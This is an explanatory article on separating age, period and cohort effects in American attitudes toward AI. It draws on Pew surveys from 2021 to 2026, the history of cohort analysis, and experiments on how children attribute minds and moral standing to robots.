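# Separating age effects from cohort effects in attitudes toward AI

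## Age, period and cohort effects in views of AI

Younger and older people hold different attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI), and social scientists want to know whether the difference comes from how old people are or from when they were born. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what AI would do to society over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative impact, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. Similar shares of the two groups expected a positive impact, at 14% and 15%. The main difference was that older adults were more often unsure.

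People under 30 in 2026 are gloomier about AI than 65-year-olds are, but that may change by the time they start turning 65 in the 2060s. If they are pessimistic because they are young (an age effect), they will become less so as they get older, the next young adults will be pessimistic in turn, and national opinion need not move. If the pessimism is particular to people born around the turn of the century (a cohort effect), they will keep it into old age, and the country will grow more pessimistic as they replace their elders, even if nobody changes their mind. This process is called *cohort turnover*. The pessimism may also be a response to conditions in 2026 (a period effect), in which case people of every age will become less pessimistic.

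An *attitude* is a person's favourable, unfavourable or mixed evaluation of something, along with the hopes and worries that go with it. Attitudes are distinct from behaviour. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group but also the most likely to use chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT that hold a conversation). 66% of them did, compared with 23% of those 65 and older.

### Three kinds of effect

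An *age effect* is a change in attitude that comes from growing older or reaching a stage of life. Entering the labour market may produce one, because a 22-year-old looking for a first job has more to lose from automation than a retiree on a pension. If career stage drives that worry, it should ease at retirement. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), a Pew report, found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs in June 2026, against 63% of those 65 and older. In 2024, the figures were 61% and 58%. Young adults were at the start of their careers then too, so life stage can explain the wider gap in 2026 only in combination with something that happened in between.

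In children, much of the age effect is *developmental change*, which happens as their thinking, feeling and social understanding mature. A child may believe at five that a voice assistant has feelings and find the idea silly at twelve, whatever the year.

A *period effect* influences people of all ages at around the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and between Pew Research Center's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 to 16 percentage points in each of four age groups. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, but getting one year older is unlikely to have moved both 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds that far in the same direction. Pew's 2023 statement *How Pew Research Center will report on generations moving forward* gives the older example of the Watergate scandal, after which trust in government fell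 among Americans of all ages.

A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people born at different times, and a *birth cohort* is all the people born in a given year or span of years. For example, a child born in 2015 may have talked to a voice assistant before learning to read, while someone born in 1955 was about 67 when ChatGPT came out and had long since formed an idea of what computers can do. *Historical Statistics of the United States* lists the advent of television, along with war and depression, among the events that seem to have a lasting effect on people who come of age at the time. No one knows yet whether chatbots will have such an effect, since a child who was ten when ChatGPT came out is only about 14 now.

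Voting gives a better-documented case. Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, recounts work by Firebaugh and Chen on American women, who gained a nationwide right to vote in 1920. In national elections from 1952 to 1988, women who had lived longest without the vote still turned out less than men of their own generation. The gap was smaller the younger a woman had been in 1920, and it disappeared among those too young to have noticed their exclusion or not yet born. This is persuasive because the gap still tracked how long women had lived without the vote, decades after they gained it.

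The example also shows how cohort effects arise. The law changed for everybody on the same date, but women of different ages responded differently, and those differences lasted. ChatGPT's release could work in the same way, affecting the whole population at first but having a lasting effect only on people who were a certain age when it happened. In the first few years, a temporary reaction looks the same as a lasting one.

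### What a survey can observe

Suppose a woman born in 2000 answers the same question about AI in 2021 and again in 2026. At 21 she reports mixed feelings, and at 26 she reports mostly concern. In between, she finished university and started work, but she also lived through the arrival of ChatGPT, so her change in view could reflect getting older or the events of the period. Comparing her with another 26-year-old in 2026 does not help to separate the two, because that person was also born in 2000. Ignoring exact birthdays, any two of age, survey date and birth year determine the third, so together they provide, in Smith's words, "only two pieces of information, not three". Statisticians call the resulting difficulty the *identification problem*.

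Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, point out that no intervention could change a person's cohort while leaving age and date as they are. They treat age, period and cohort as stand-ins for causes that researchers have usually not measured. For the woman born in 2000, "age" stands for her first job, among other things, and "period" for ChatGPT. These causes are not bound by the arithmetic that links age, period and cohort. She could have turned 26 without any company having released a chatbot, and some people of 26 have worked for eight years while others are still studying.

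Each of the basic survey designs mixes a different pair of effects. A *cross-section* is a survey of different people at one date. A 66-year-old in the survey is 40 years older than a 26-year-old and was also born 40 years earlier, so any difference in their views of AI may be an age effect, a cohort effect or some of each.

In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers put the same questions to a fresh sample at each of several dates. Comparing 26-year-olds in 2021 with 26-year-olds in 2026 holds age constant, but the two groups were born and surveyed five years apart, so period and cohort effects are mixed. Researchers can also follow a cohort without following any one person. Comparing 21-year-olds in 2021 with 26-year-olds in 2026 holds cohort constant but mixes age and period effects. Both of these samples come from the same pool of people, apart from deaths and migration.

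A *panel* is a study that questions the same people more than once, and each round is called a *wave*. Panels show who changed. If a tenth of a cohort grows more worried about AI and another tenth grows less worried, a repeated cross-section will show no overall change, while a panel will detect both shifts. Fosse and Winship warn that panels still do not escape the identification problem. Between waves, people born in 2000 grow older and also live through new events, so a panel of them cannot by itself separate the effects of the two.

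### Where the idea of a cohort came from

The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in *The Problem of Generations* (1928) that time of birth matters because early impressions form a "natural view of the world". People interpret later experiences in relation to that view, even if they spend their lives rejecting it. The same event therefore means something different to a person with decades of experience than to a young person.

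Mannheim argued that people born at the same time form a generation only if they also share experiences, a condition that popular talk of generations tends to drop. Young people in China and Germany around 1800, for example, had no experiences in common. Even within Prussia, peasants' sons in remote districts belonged to the same actual generation as young people in the towns only once the wars against Napoleon drew them into the same upheaval. Mannheim also rejected the assumption that the young are naturally progressive and the old conservative. By that reasoning, young people will not necessarily be enthusiastic about a new technology, and the American figures on AI fit this view well.

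The classic numerical demonstration came from medicine. In 1930 tuberculosis killed 127 of every 100,000 Massachusetts men aged 50 to 59, but only 81 of every 100,000 aged 20 to 29. The epidemiologist Wade Hampton Frost had for some years read such figures as an age effect. He supposed that the disease had become too weak to kill many vigorous young adults and instead killed people later, once their resistance declined. Then he rearranged the death rates to follow the children of 1880, 1890 and later decades through their lives. In each cohort, adult deaths peaked between the ages of 20 and 29, so no cohort had experienced the pattern his biological explanation was meant to account for. The men in their fifties in 1930 had faced an even higher risk when they were young, and their high death rate was what remained of it. In a letter printed with *The Age Selection of Mortality From Tuberculosis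 in Successive Decades* (Frost 1939), he wrote that the new table showed "what should have been but was not obvious to me".

Others noticed generational patterns in tuberculosis deaths before Frost. According to *Year of Birth Effects in the Historical Decline of Tuberculosis Mortality*, Brownlee described them in England and Wales in 1916, and the Norwegian physician Andvord recognised them in several countries in the 1920s. Comstock (2001), in *Cohort analysis*, nonetheless credits Frost's paper, published the year after his death, with drawing attention to the method.

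The demographer Norman Ryder's *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted in 1985) made the cohort a general tool for studying society. Societies outlive their members through what he called "demographic metabolism", the steady replacement of old cohorts by new ones, and each new cohort is an opportunity for change. Ryder's encyclopedia article *Cohort Analysis* (1968) described the mistake Frost had made at first. People of different ages at one date also belong to different cohorts, he wrote, and researchers using a cross-section are tempted to forget this. He also recommended using "generation" only for parents and children and "cohort" for people born around the same time, since "generation" already had too many meanings.

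### Generation labels

Reports on AI attitudes often use labels such as "Gen Z" and "Millennials", which refer to spans of birth years. In *Defining generations*, written for Pew, Dimock (2019) classed people born from 1981 to 1996 as Millennials and anyone born from 1997 on as Generation Z. His reasons included that most of the younger group have little or no memory of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the oldest of them were ten when the iPhone came out. But he conceded that such cutoffs "aren't an exact science" and expected the data to show a continuum more than a threshold. He also left open whether Generation Z's habits and views would last or were features of adolescence that would fade.

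A finding that "Gen Z distrusts AI" could likewise reflect either age or cohort. In 2026 the oldest members of Generation Z turn 29, so among adults "Gen Z" and "under 30" cover almost exactly the same people. The choice of label suggests a cohort effect or an age effect, but the data are the same. Journalists also use the Gen Z label loosely. In *Youth poll*, an article for the news site Axios, Talev (2026) reported on how "Gen Zers and young Millennials view AI", but a chart description in the article calls all 1,075 respondents, aged 18 to 34, Gen Z. By Dimock's line, those over 30 are Millennials. Even with the correct labels, a poll of people aged 18 to 34 at one date cannot separate the effect of their youth from that of their birth years.

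Pew has since used generational labels more sparingly. Under its 2023 guidelines, it compares generations only when it has older data that show each one at a similar stage of life. This means comparing today's young adults with young adults at some earlier date, which Pew judged to require decades of data. In separate advice to readers, Pew noted that a generation's reputation can differ greatly from its opinions. Many good surveys during the Vietnam War found younger Americans more supportive of the war than their elders, even though Baby Boomers are famous for opposing it. Most young people were not at college, where the protests took place.

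One defense of generational labels, made in the American Survey Center's *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?*, is that grouping people by decade of birth would be no less arbitrary, and that a common definition gives researchers and journalists a consistent benchmark. A fixed span of birth years does let an analyst track one cohort from survey to survey, whereas the membership of "under 30" keeps changing. But analysts can fix the birth years without using a generation's name or the generalizations about its character that usually come with it.

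### Why AI is a hard case

Ageing and cohort turnover are slow, but concern about AI among Americans under 30 rose from 31% to 55% between 2021 and 2026. In those five years some people moved from study into work or from work into retirement, but most stayed at roughly the same stage of life. Turnover is faster in a narrow age bracket than in the whole population. Even so, only five of the twelve birth years in the 18-to-29 group were replaced, and the other seven remained.

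AI has changed quickly. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021. By February 2026, Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years before, though the wording of the question had changed somewhat. Use rose in every age group and nearly doubled among people 65 and older, from 12% to 23%. News coverage also shifted, and by the summer of 2026 young adults' hostility toward AI had made headlines. Such rapid changes can produce a new period effect every year or two, each large enough to hide a slow drift due to ageing or cohort replacement. They also change what people have in mind when they answer a question about "AI". When someone born in 2000 turns 65 in 2065, survey questions about AI will refer to a different technology.

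Fast change may also create narrower cohorts than the usual generational labels capture. Mannheim expected that as change sped up, young people would experience smaller and smaller changes as significant. Somebody born in 2004 had finished or nearly finished school when ChatGPT appeared, while somebody born in 2012 was in primary school, yet both are Gen Z. Grouping people by their age when an innovation arrived, one of the alternatives Pew lists, would put these two people in different groups. But narrower groups mean smaller samples, and a survey of 5,000 adults includes only about 70 people for each year of birth.

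## What a single survey can say about age

Suppose that in 2020 researchers ask 5-year-olds and 10-year-olds how much a robot can feel, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the 10-year-olds answer one point lower on average. The older group has had five more years of growing up. They were also born in 2010 instead of 2015. Since both groups answered in the same year, any period effect that moves all ages equally drops out of the comparison. Write *α* for the steady change in ratings with each year of growing older (the age trend) and *γ* for the steady change with each later year of birth (the cohort trend). The gap between the two groups is 5*α* − 5*γ*, which gives, per year of age:

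**difference between ages at one date = *α* − *γ***

The cohort trend has a minus sign because people who are older on a given date were born earlier. In this example *α* − *γ* is −0.2. This could mean that children lose 0.2 points a year as they grow up and birth year makes no difference. It could also mean that children don't change their minds as they grow up, and those born a year later rate robots 0.2 points higher. Or children could lose 0.3 points a year while each new birth year starts out 0.1 points more sceptical, in which case the survey understates the effect of growing up. A bigger sample would give a more precise estimate of the −0.2, but it would not help separate the age effect from the cohort effect.

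Developmental psychologists usually interpret a difference between age groups in a single survey as an age effect. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) described robots with different mental capacities to children aged 6 to 9 and reported that differences in how the children evaluated them "emerged between ages 7 and 8". "Emerged" describes a change within children, but the 7-year-olds and 8-year-olds in a cross-sectional study are different children. Interpreting the difference as an age effect is still often reasonable, because children born a year apart usually grow up in much the same world, although that is less certain with AI.

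### Four experiments with robots, bears and rocks

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom studied whether people think a robot has a mind and whether they think it matters morally how others treat it. They ran three experiments with a total of 415 children and one with 156 adults, all in the United States and Canada.

In Experiment 1, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a character named Drew. Depending on the group, Drew was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. A boy named Matt pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. The children judged whether this hurt Drew, whether Matt meant to do it and whether he should get in trouble. They then judged Drew's *agency* (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and his *experience* (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). The researchers scored answers from 0 for "no"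 to 3 for "a lot".

The children gave the robot nearly as much agency as the boy, 2.19 against 2.26, and gave the bear 0.90. They rated experience at 2.50 for the boy, 1.75 for the robot and 1.25 for the bear. They thought Matt deserved about as much punishment for hurting the robot as for hurting the boy.

Adults who answered the same questions in Experiment 2 disagreed. They still granted the robot some agency (1.79), but rated its experience at only 0.34, close to the bear's 0.29. They also thought the robot suffered no more than the bear.

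Experiment 3 examined when the change happens. Each of 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged all three characters and was asked whether it was "okay" to hurt Drew, instead of whether it hurt him. Older children attributed less agency and less experience to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger children did, and were more willing to say that hurting the robot was okay. Children who attributed less experience to a character tended to see hurting it as more acceptable, and experience predicted this better than agency did.

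In Experiment 4, the researchers added a rock to the characters. They gave 151 children, again aged 5 to 10, four tokens at a time to keep or share with each character. The children could exchange the tokens they kept for a prize, so sharing meant giving something up. Older children shared less with the robot relative to the boy, but they also shared less with the bear and the rock.

The table shows how much each measure changes per year of age, relative to the human boy. The standard errors imply that the changes are in points on the 0-to-3 scale, or in tokens for sharing. The −0.25 for the bear's experience in Experiment 3 is calculated from the published trends for agency and for both capacities combined.

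| Measure | Robot | Toy bear | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (Experiment 3) | −0.34 | about −0.25 | |
| Agency (Experiment 3) | −0.22 | −0.35 | |
| Wrongness of hurting Drew (Experiment 3) | −0.10 | −0.13 | |
| Punishment for Matt (Experiment 3) | −0.13 | −0.16 | |
| Experience (Experiment 4) | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Agency (Experiment 4) | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Tokens shared (Experiment 4) | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.21 |

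Reinecke and colleagues call this a "developmental shift" and never discuss cohort effects. They also hope children's views may help forecast how people will get along with machines in the future. But children's views can forecast those of future adults only if the children keep them, which a developmental shift would make less likely.

*Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2021) reported the first three experiments at a conference, so the children in them took part before ChatGPT existed. Experiment 3 started before the COVID-19 pandemic and finished over Zoom, which means its children were born between about 2008 and 2016. Because Apple launched the voice assistant Siri in 2011, the youngest of them had talking machines around them from birth and the oldest did not. Experiment 4 has no published date, but it does not appear in the 2021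 paper and the journal received the full manuscript in June 2024, so some of its children may have taken part after the release of ChatGPT.

### The idea of a new category

The main argument for a cohort effect comes from an experiment reported in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). It introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to the humanoid robot Robovie. Hidden operators controlled the robot, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person nearby was controlling it. Robovie chatted with each child for about 15 minutes, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was scared of the dark.

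In interviews afterwards, 54% of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98%) objected to doing the same to a person, and nobody objected to doing it to a broom. Answers differed by age, but not in a steady direction. Robovie had feelings according to 67% of the 9-year-olds, 70% of the 12-year-olds and 43% of the 15-year-olds. Average scores on a 14-point scale of moral standing were 8.3, 8.9 and 5.6. The researchers were cautious about the lower figures for 15-year-olds because they had not interviewed any adults, and they noted that adolescents might be the most sceptical age group.

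When Kahn and colleagues asked children whether the robot Robovie was a living being, 38% would not say yes or no. One called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues speculated that people are creating a new kind of being, which is neither an animal nor an ordinary object, just as orange is neither red nor yellow. Researchers call this the *new ontological category hypothesis*, where an ontological category is one of the basic kinds into which people sort everything that exists.

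The hypothesis is partly about cohorts. Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, spells out its prediction that today's adults will keep treating robots as odd exceptions, while children who grow up among them will come to see a third category as normal. She doubts this would be unprecedented, because people have always had trouble placing plants, germs and spirits. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, had already written that a "cohort effect may become apparent" among children who grow up with sophisticated robots. They recommended longitudinal studies to separate this effect from development.

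Severson and Carlson also proposed that if children's beliefs about robots faded as they grew up, this would count against a new category. That inference holds if the same children change their minds, but in a single survey, a lasting cohort effect could produce the same decline across ages.

### Evidence that children grow out of it

The differences are so large that a pure cohort explanation is hard to believe. If growing up had no effect, the robot's trend of −0.32 in Experiment 4 would mean that each later birth year rated its experience 0.32 points higher. At that rate, ratings would move across the entire 0-to-3 scale in less than ten birth years, and children born around 2000 would have granted robots almost no feelings. But Kahn and colleagues published their coding manual in 2010, so their 9- and 12-year-olds were born around 2000 or earlier, and about two-thirds of them thought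 Robovie had feelings. A live robot that begs to stay out of a closet is more persuasive than a cartoon, so the levels in the two studies are not comparable, but it is hard to attribute a difference this large to the robot alone. This objection would not apply if attitudes had jumped suddenly between neighbouring birth years instead of changing steadily, but the jump would then need an explanation.

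Researchers can also check whether children's beliefs vary with their contact with technology. Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) argue in *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life* that if voice assistants are changing how a generation thinks, children in that generation who have had more contact with them should think differently from those who have had less.

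In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of an Amazon Alexa voice assistant, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and Nao, a small humanoid robot, then asked them what each machine could feel and think and how people should treat it. For each additional year of age, ratings of experience were 0.18 to 0.25 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the machine. Ratings of mental abilities were 0.16 points lower and ratings of moral treatment 0.14 points lower. About 8% of the children took part over Zoom in April 2020 and the rest in a museum or laboratory, so these were roughly the same birth cohorts as in Reinecke's Experiment 3.

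Parents reported which of four kinds of device their child had used, and this exposure had no significant effect on any of the ratings. Ratings of experience also fell fastest for Nao, which only 11% of the children knew, compared with 82% for Alexa and 69% for Roomba. If early contact with household machines caused the pattern, the trends should be steepest for the machines that children had at home. However, the exposure measure did not record how often a child used a device or from what age. Most of the children had used at least one, and a cohort effect could also reach children through friends, films and school.

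The best argument for an age effect comes from the toy bear and the rock. Growing up with AI should not change how children think about rocks, yet in Experiment 4 older children attributed less experience to the rock than younger children did, by 0.18 points per year of age, and less to the bear, by 0.21. The natural explanation is that children attribute minds less readily as they mature. Flanagan and colleagues cite earlier findings that children also attribute fewer such qualities to animals and spiritual beings as they get older. Part of the decline may be in pretending. Some young children gave tokens to the rock, and Severson and Carlson report that about a third of 9-year-olds have imaginary companions, compared with 9% of 12-year-olds. A decline with age in either belief or pretending would be an age effect.

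### How much is left for a cohort effect

Comparing the robot with the control objects gives a rough estimate of how much a cohort effect could explain. In Experiment 4, the trend in experience was −0.32 for the robot and averaged −0.195 for the bear and the rock. The difference is −0.125, or about 39% of the robot's trend, with a 95% interval of about −0.06 to −0.19 (19% to 59% of the trend) based on the published standard errors. This interval is probably a little too narrow, because the published model treats a child's two answers about the same object as nearly independent. If growing up lowers ratings of robots, bears and rocks equally, the cohort trend is about 0.125 points per birth year, which is a sizeable effect. In Experiment 3, where the bear was the only control, the difference is slightly smaller, at about −0.09.

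That remainder appears only for experience. On every other measure in the table, the robot's ratings fell no faster than those of the control objects, and sometimes more slowly. This includes all three measures of moral standing: the wrongness of hurting Drew, Matt's punishment and the tokens. For a cohort effect to explain this, children born later would have to grant robots more feeling without granting them more thought or caring more about them. The pattern is easier to explain if children learn what machines are like. An older child knows that a robot can store facts and follow a plan but does not get hungry. Children of any cohort that has such machines can learn this as they grow. When Flanagan and colleagues asked why Alexa cannot get upset, one 6-year-old said she had tried it and Alexa had answered that it wasn't sure about that.

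The remainder may also come from the difference in starting ratings. In Experiment 1, children rated the robot's experience 1.4 times as high as the bear's (1.75 against 1.25), so the robot's ratings had further to fall. If ratings shrink in proportion to their starting level, a trend of −0.21 for the bear would correspond to one of about −0.29 for the robot. That would leave only 0.03 of the 0.32, well within the margin of error. This calculation is rough because the starting levels come from a different group of children, but it shows that the figures can be explained without a cohort effect.

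A toy bear is an imperfect control, because some toys now talk, and children used to them may attribute more feeling to silent toys. If so, subtracting the bear's trend removes part of the cohort effect. The rock is a safer control, and using it alone leaves a remainder of −0.14, with an interval from −0.07 to −0.21.

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) also complicates the idea of a general decline. It reports no relationship between children's age and the agency or experience they ascribed to "SmartBot", a generative AI with no physical body. The paper suggests that the lack of a body may weaken or delay the usual decline. If children ascribed less agency and experience to everything non-human as they got older, SmartBot's ratings should have fallen with age too. But finding no relationship with age in a single survey means only that the age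 and cohort trends are equal, and both could be zero.

### The study that would decide it

The most useful next step would be to repeat Experiment 4 with new children of the same ages, using the same pictures, questions and tokens. Children aged 5 to 10 in 2027 will have been born between about 2016 and 2022, so almost all of them will be too young to have been in Experiment 3.

Suppose the whole remainder of 0.125 points per birth year is a cohort effect. If nothing else has changed, children of a given age should then rate the robot's experience about 0.6 points higher after five years and 1.25 points higher after ten. If the decline is purely developmental, children of each age should give the same ratings as children of that age did before. With about 150 children in each study and the spread of answers seen in Experiment 1, the standard error of the difference between the two averages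 would be about 0.15 points, so a shift of 0.6 would be easy to detect.

The rock's ratings would be an important check. If they rose as much as the robot's, the new sample would probably be more playful or generous in general, and AI would be an unlikely cause of the increase.

If children's ratings rose only for the robot, development alone could not explain the change, but it could still be a period effect. Children and adults might both think more of robots after years of using chatbots. The repeat should therefore include adults, whom Reinecke and colleagues planned to test in Experiment 4 but left out. Experiment 2 provides an earlier adult baseline for the boy, the robot and the bear. If adults' ratings stayed near that baseline while children's rose, a cohort effect would become more plausible, although children might just react more strongly to new technology and lose interest once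 the novelty wore off. Following several birth cohorts as they grow up would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

Comparing birth cohorts requires participants of the same ages. Festerling and colleagues built on a 2008 study by Bernstein and Crowley of how children think about robots, using participants born about a decade later. But the original children were 4 to 7 and the new ones 7 to 11, so a difference between the two studies could come from either age or birth year. Festerling and colleagues rightly called their work an extension rather than a replication.

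## American concern about AI in repeated surveys, 2021 to 2026

Between November 2021 and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked American adults six times how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. They could say they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Researchers therefore have answers to the same question from people of the same ages at several dates, which the studies of children and robots lack. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, using figures from McClain and Park. The last column is the oldest group's figure minus the youngest group's.

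| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults | Gap, 65+ minus 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 12 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 | 16 |
| August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 | 19 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 4 |

Each row is a cross-section, and each column is a repeated cross-section of one age bracket. The table does not follow any cohort over time, because people age out of the brackets.

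The surveys are also unevenly spaced. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the second began on 12 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the third began less than eight months later. National concern rose 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between these two surveys.

### Opposite lessons from 2024 and 2026

In the figures available in August 2024, concern rose with age, from 39% of adults under 30 to 59% of those 65 and older. The age groups had ranked in the same order in all four surveys up to then, and the gap had widened each time. People may become warier of AI as they age, in which case young adults would eventually become as concerned as their elders. Alternatively, people born later may be permanently more at ease with AI, and national concern would slowly fall as they replaced older cohorts.

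By June 2026, concern fell with age among adults under 65, from 55% in the youngest group to 51% and then 47%, but the oldest group did not follow this pattern. These figures alone might suggest that being young makes people anxious about AI, or that a more hostile generation had reached adulthood. Someone who attributed the differences to age would have expected young adults to become more concerned by their fifties based on the 2024 figures, but less concerned based on the 2026 figures.

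Ageing could not have reversed the pattern so quickly. The 20-point gap in 2024 was between people about 50 years apart in age, or 0.4 points per year of age. At that rate, getting two years older would have raised concern among under-30s by less than one point, but it rose by 16.

The gap depends only on *α* − *γ*, the age trend minus the cohort trend, so steady trends would have produced the same gap in every survey. If the gap really shrank from 20 points to 4 in 22 months, something affected younger and older adults differently.

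Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%, and the share who felt both equally or gave no answer fell from 42% to 34%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points, but the share who were more excited rose only from 7% to 8%. Nearly all of the shift in this older group was toward mixed feelings.

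### Sampling error and survey method

Age groups are much smaller than the full sample. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) used the same June 2026 survey and gave the size of each group. The survey included 569 adults under 30 (margin of error ±4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence), 1,256 aged 30 to 49 (±3.1), 902 aged 50 to 64 (±3.5) and 756 aged 65 and older (±3.9).

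The margin of error for a difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than either group's own margin. For the oldest and youngest groups in 2026, it is about 6 points, so their 4-point gap could easily be zero. The 8-point difference between under-30s and people aged 50 to 64 is just outside its margin, also about 6 points.

The same calculation applies to changes over time. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) lists 761 adults under 30 in the June 2025 survey, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the rise from 47% to 55% over the following year is 8 points, give or take 6. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2024) lists 5,410 respondents of all ages for August 2024, slightly more than the 5,023 in 2025, so the margin for under-30s was probably similar. On that basis, the two-year rise is about 16 points, give or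 take 6, and the fall among people aged 50 to 64 is about 9 points, give or take 5. With four age groups and six surveys, a few differences will look large by chance. But the figures for under-30s rose twice in a row, from 39% to 47% to 55%, and those for people aged 50 to 64 fell twice in a row, from 56% to 52% to 47%, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single change in each group.

Polls of young people alone can be more precise. The Axios poll that Talev reported had a margin of error of about 3 points, but it included no older respondents for comparison.

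Changes in method do not explain the reversal either. In 2021 the question began by describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew Research Center dropped this introduction from 2022 on, and national concern rose only from 37% to 38%. All interviews took place online until June 2024, and since then a few people have answered by telephone. They made up about 4% of the sample in each of the last three surveys, so the mix of online and telephone interviews was stable while the age pattern reversed, although people's idea of "AI" may have changed.

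Pew draws its samples from its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) notes that all 12,932 active members were invited to that year's survey, so many people have probably answered the question more than once. The published percentages do not link each person's answers across surveys, but simple arithmetic can still rule out some explanations.

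### Could new young adults explain the rise?

The 18-to-29 group covers 12 birth years. Between August 2024 and June 2026, about two of them left (people born around 1995, who turned 30) and two entered (people born around 2007, who turned 18). The other ten stayed. Suppose that those who left were as concerned in 2024 as the group as a whole, at 39%, and that every single newcomer was concerned in 2026. Turnover would then have contributed:

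**2/12 × (100 − 39) ≈ 10 points**

Some people who were in the group both times must have become more concerned, even under an assumption chosen to maximize the effect of turnover. Under that assumption, turnover explains 10 points of the 16-point rise. To account for the other 6, concern among these people would have to rise from 39% to 46%.

Under more realistic assumptions, turnover explains much less of the rise. If 70% of the newcomers were concerned, a higher share than in any age group in any of the six surveys, turnover would account for about 5 points, and concern among those who stayed would still have risen from 39% to 52%. If the newcomers were as concerned as the rest of the group in 2026, turnover would account for less than 3 points.

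The people who left the age group were probably at least as concerned in 2024 as other young adults, since they were 28 or 29 at the time and 47% of the next age group up was concerned. If none of them had been concerned, turnover could have produced the whole rise. Sampling error is a more serious reservation, because the true rise could have been as small as 10 points. Turnover could barely have produced a rise of that size, and only if every newcomer was concerned.

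This argument works best over short periods. Between December 2022 and August 2023, less than one of the 12 birth years changed, so turnover could account for at most about 4 points of the 13-point rise in young adults' concern. From 2021 to 2026, nearly five birth years changed, so in the extreme case turnover could account for the entire 24-point rise.

People aged 50 to 64 also changed their minds, but their concern fell, by 9 points between 2024 and 2026. Two of the group's 15 birth years were replaced in that time. If the newcomers had been as concerned as the 30-to-49 group they came from (47% in 2024), turnover would have lowered concern by only about 1 point. Most of the fall must therefore have come from people born between about 1961 and 1974, who were in the group at both dates.

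National concern rose by one point in those two years, from 51% to 52%, because the changes at different ages largely cancelled out. Whatever happened after 2024 made young adults more worried but did not have that effect on people in their fifties and early sixties. The period effect of 2022 to 2023, by contrast, raised concern at every age.

### Starting a career or belonging to a generation

One possible reason is that young adults are entering the job market. In 2024 and 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The table gives the percentage in each age group who expected fewer.

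| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| All adults | 64 | 71 | +7 |

The increase was largest among the youngest adults, and people past the usual retirement age were the least likely to expect job losses. This roughly fits a life-stage explanation. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* points to slower hiring of young white-collar workers as a change between the surveys. It reports that unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% before the COVID-19 pandemic to 3.7% since 2022. In a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI.

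The timing of the hiring slowdown, however, does not closely match the rise in concern. The unemployment figure covers the whole period since 2022, but concern among under-30s dipped from 42% to 39% between 2023 and 2024 before it rose. Axios also cautions that AI causes far fewer job losses than people think, and that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may explain some of the weak hiring. Young people may still be more concerned because they believe AI is taking entry-level jobs. In that case, news coverage could raise concern without much change in the labour market.

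Job fears do not track general concern very well at other ages. The share of adults aged 30 to 49 who expect fewer jobs has risen since 2024 and now matches the share among under-30s, but their general concern rose by only 4 points. Among people aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses held steady or rose slightly while general concern fell. The question covers the country's jobs over two decades, so a 60-year-old can expect heavy job losses without having much at stake.

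Other worries about AI are just as common. In the August 2024 survey reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 66% of adults were extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information, 57% about less connection between people, 56% about job loss, and 55% about bias in decisions made by AI. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 49% of under-30s thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, compared with 39% of all adults.

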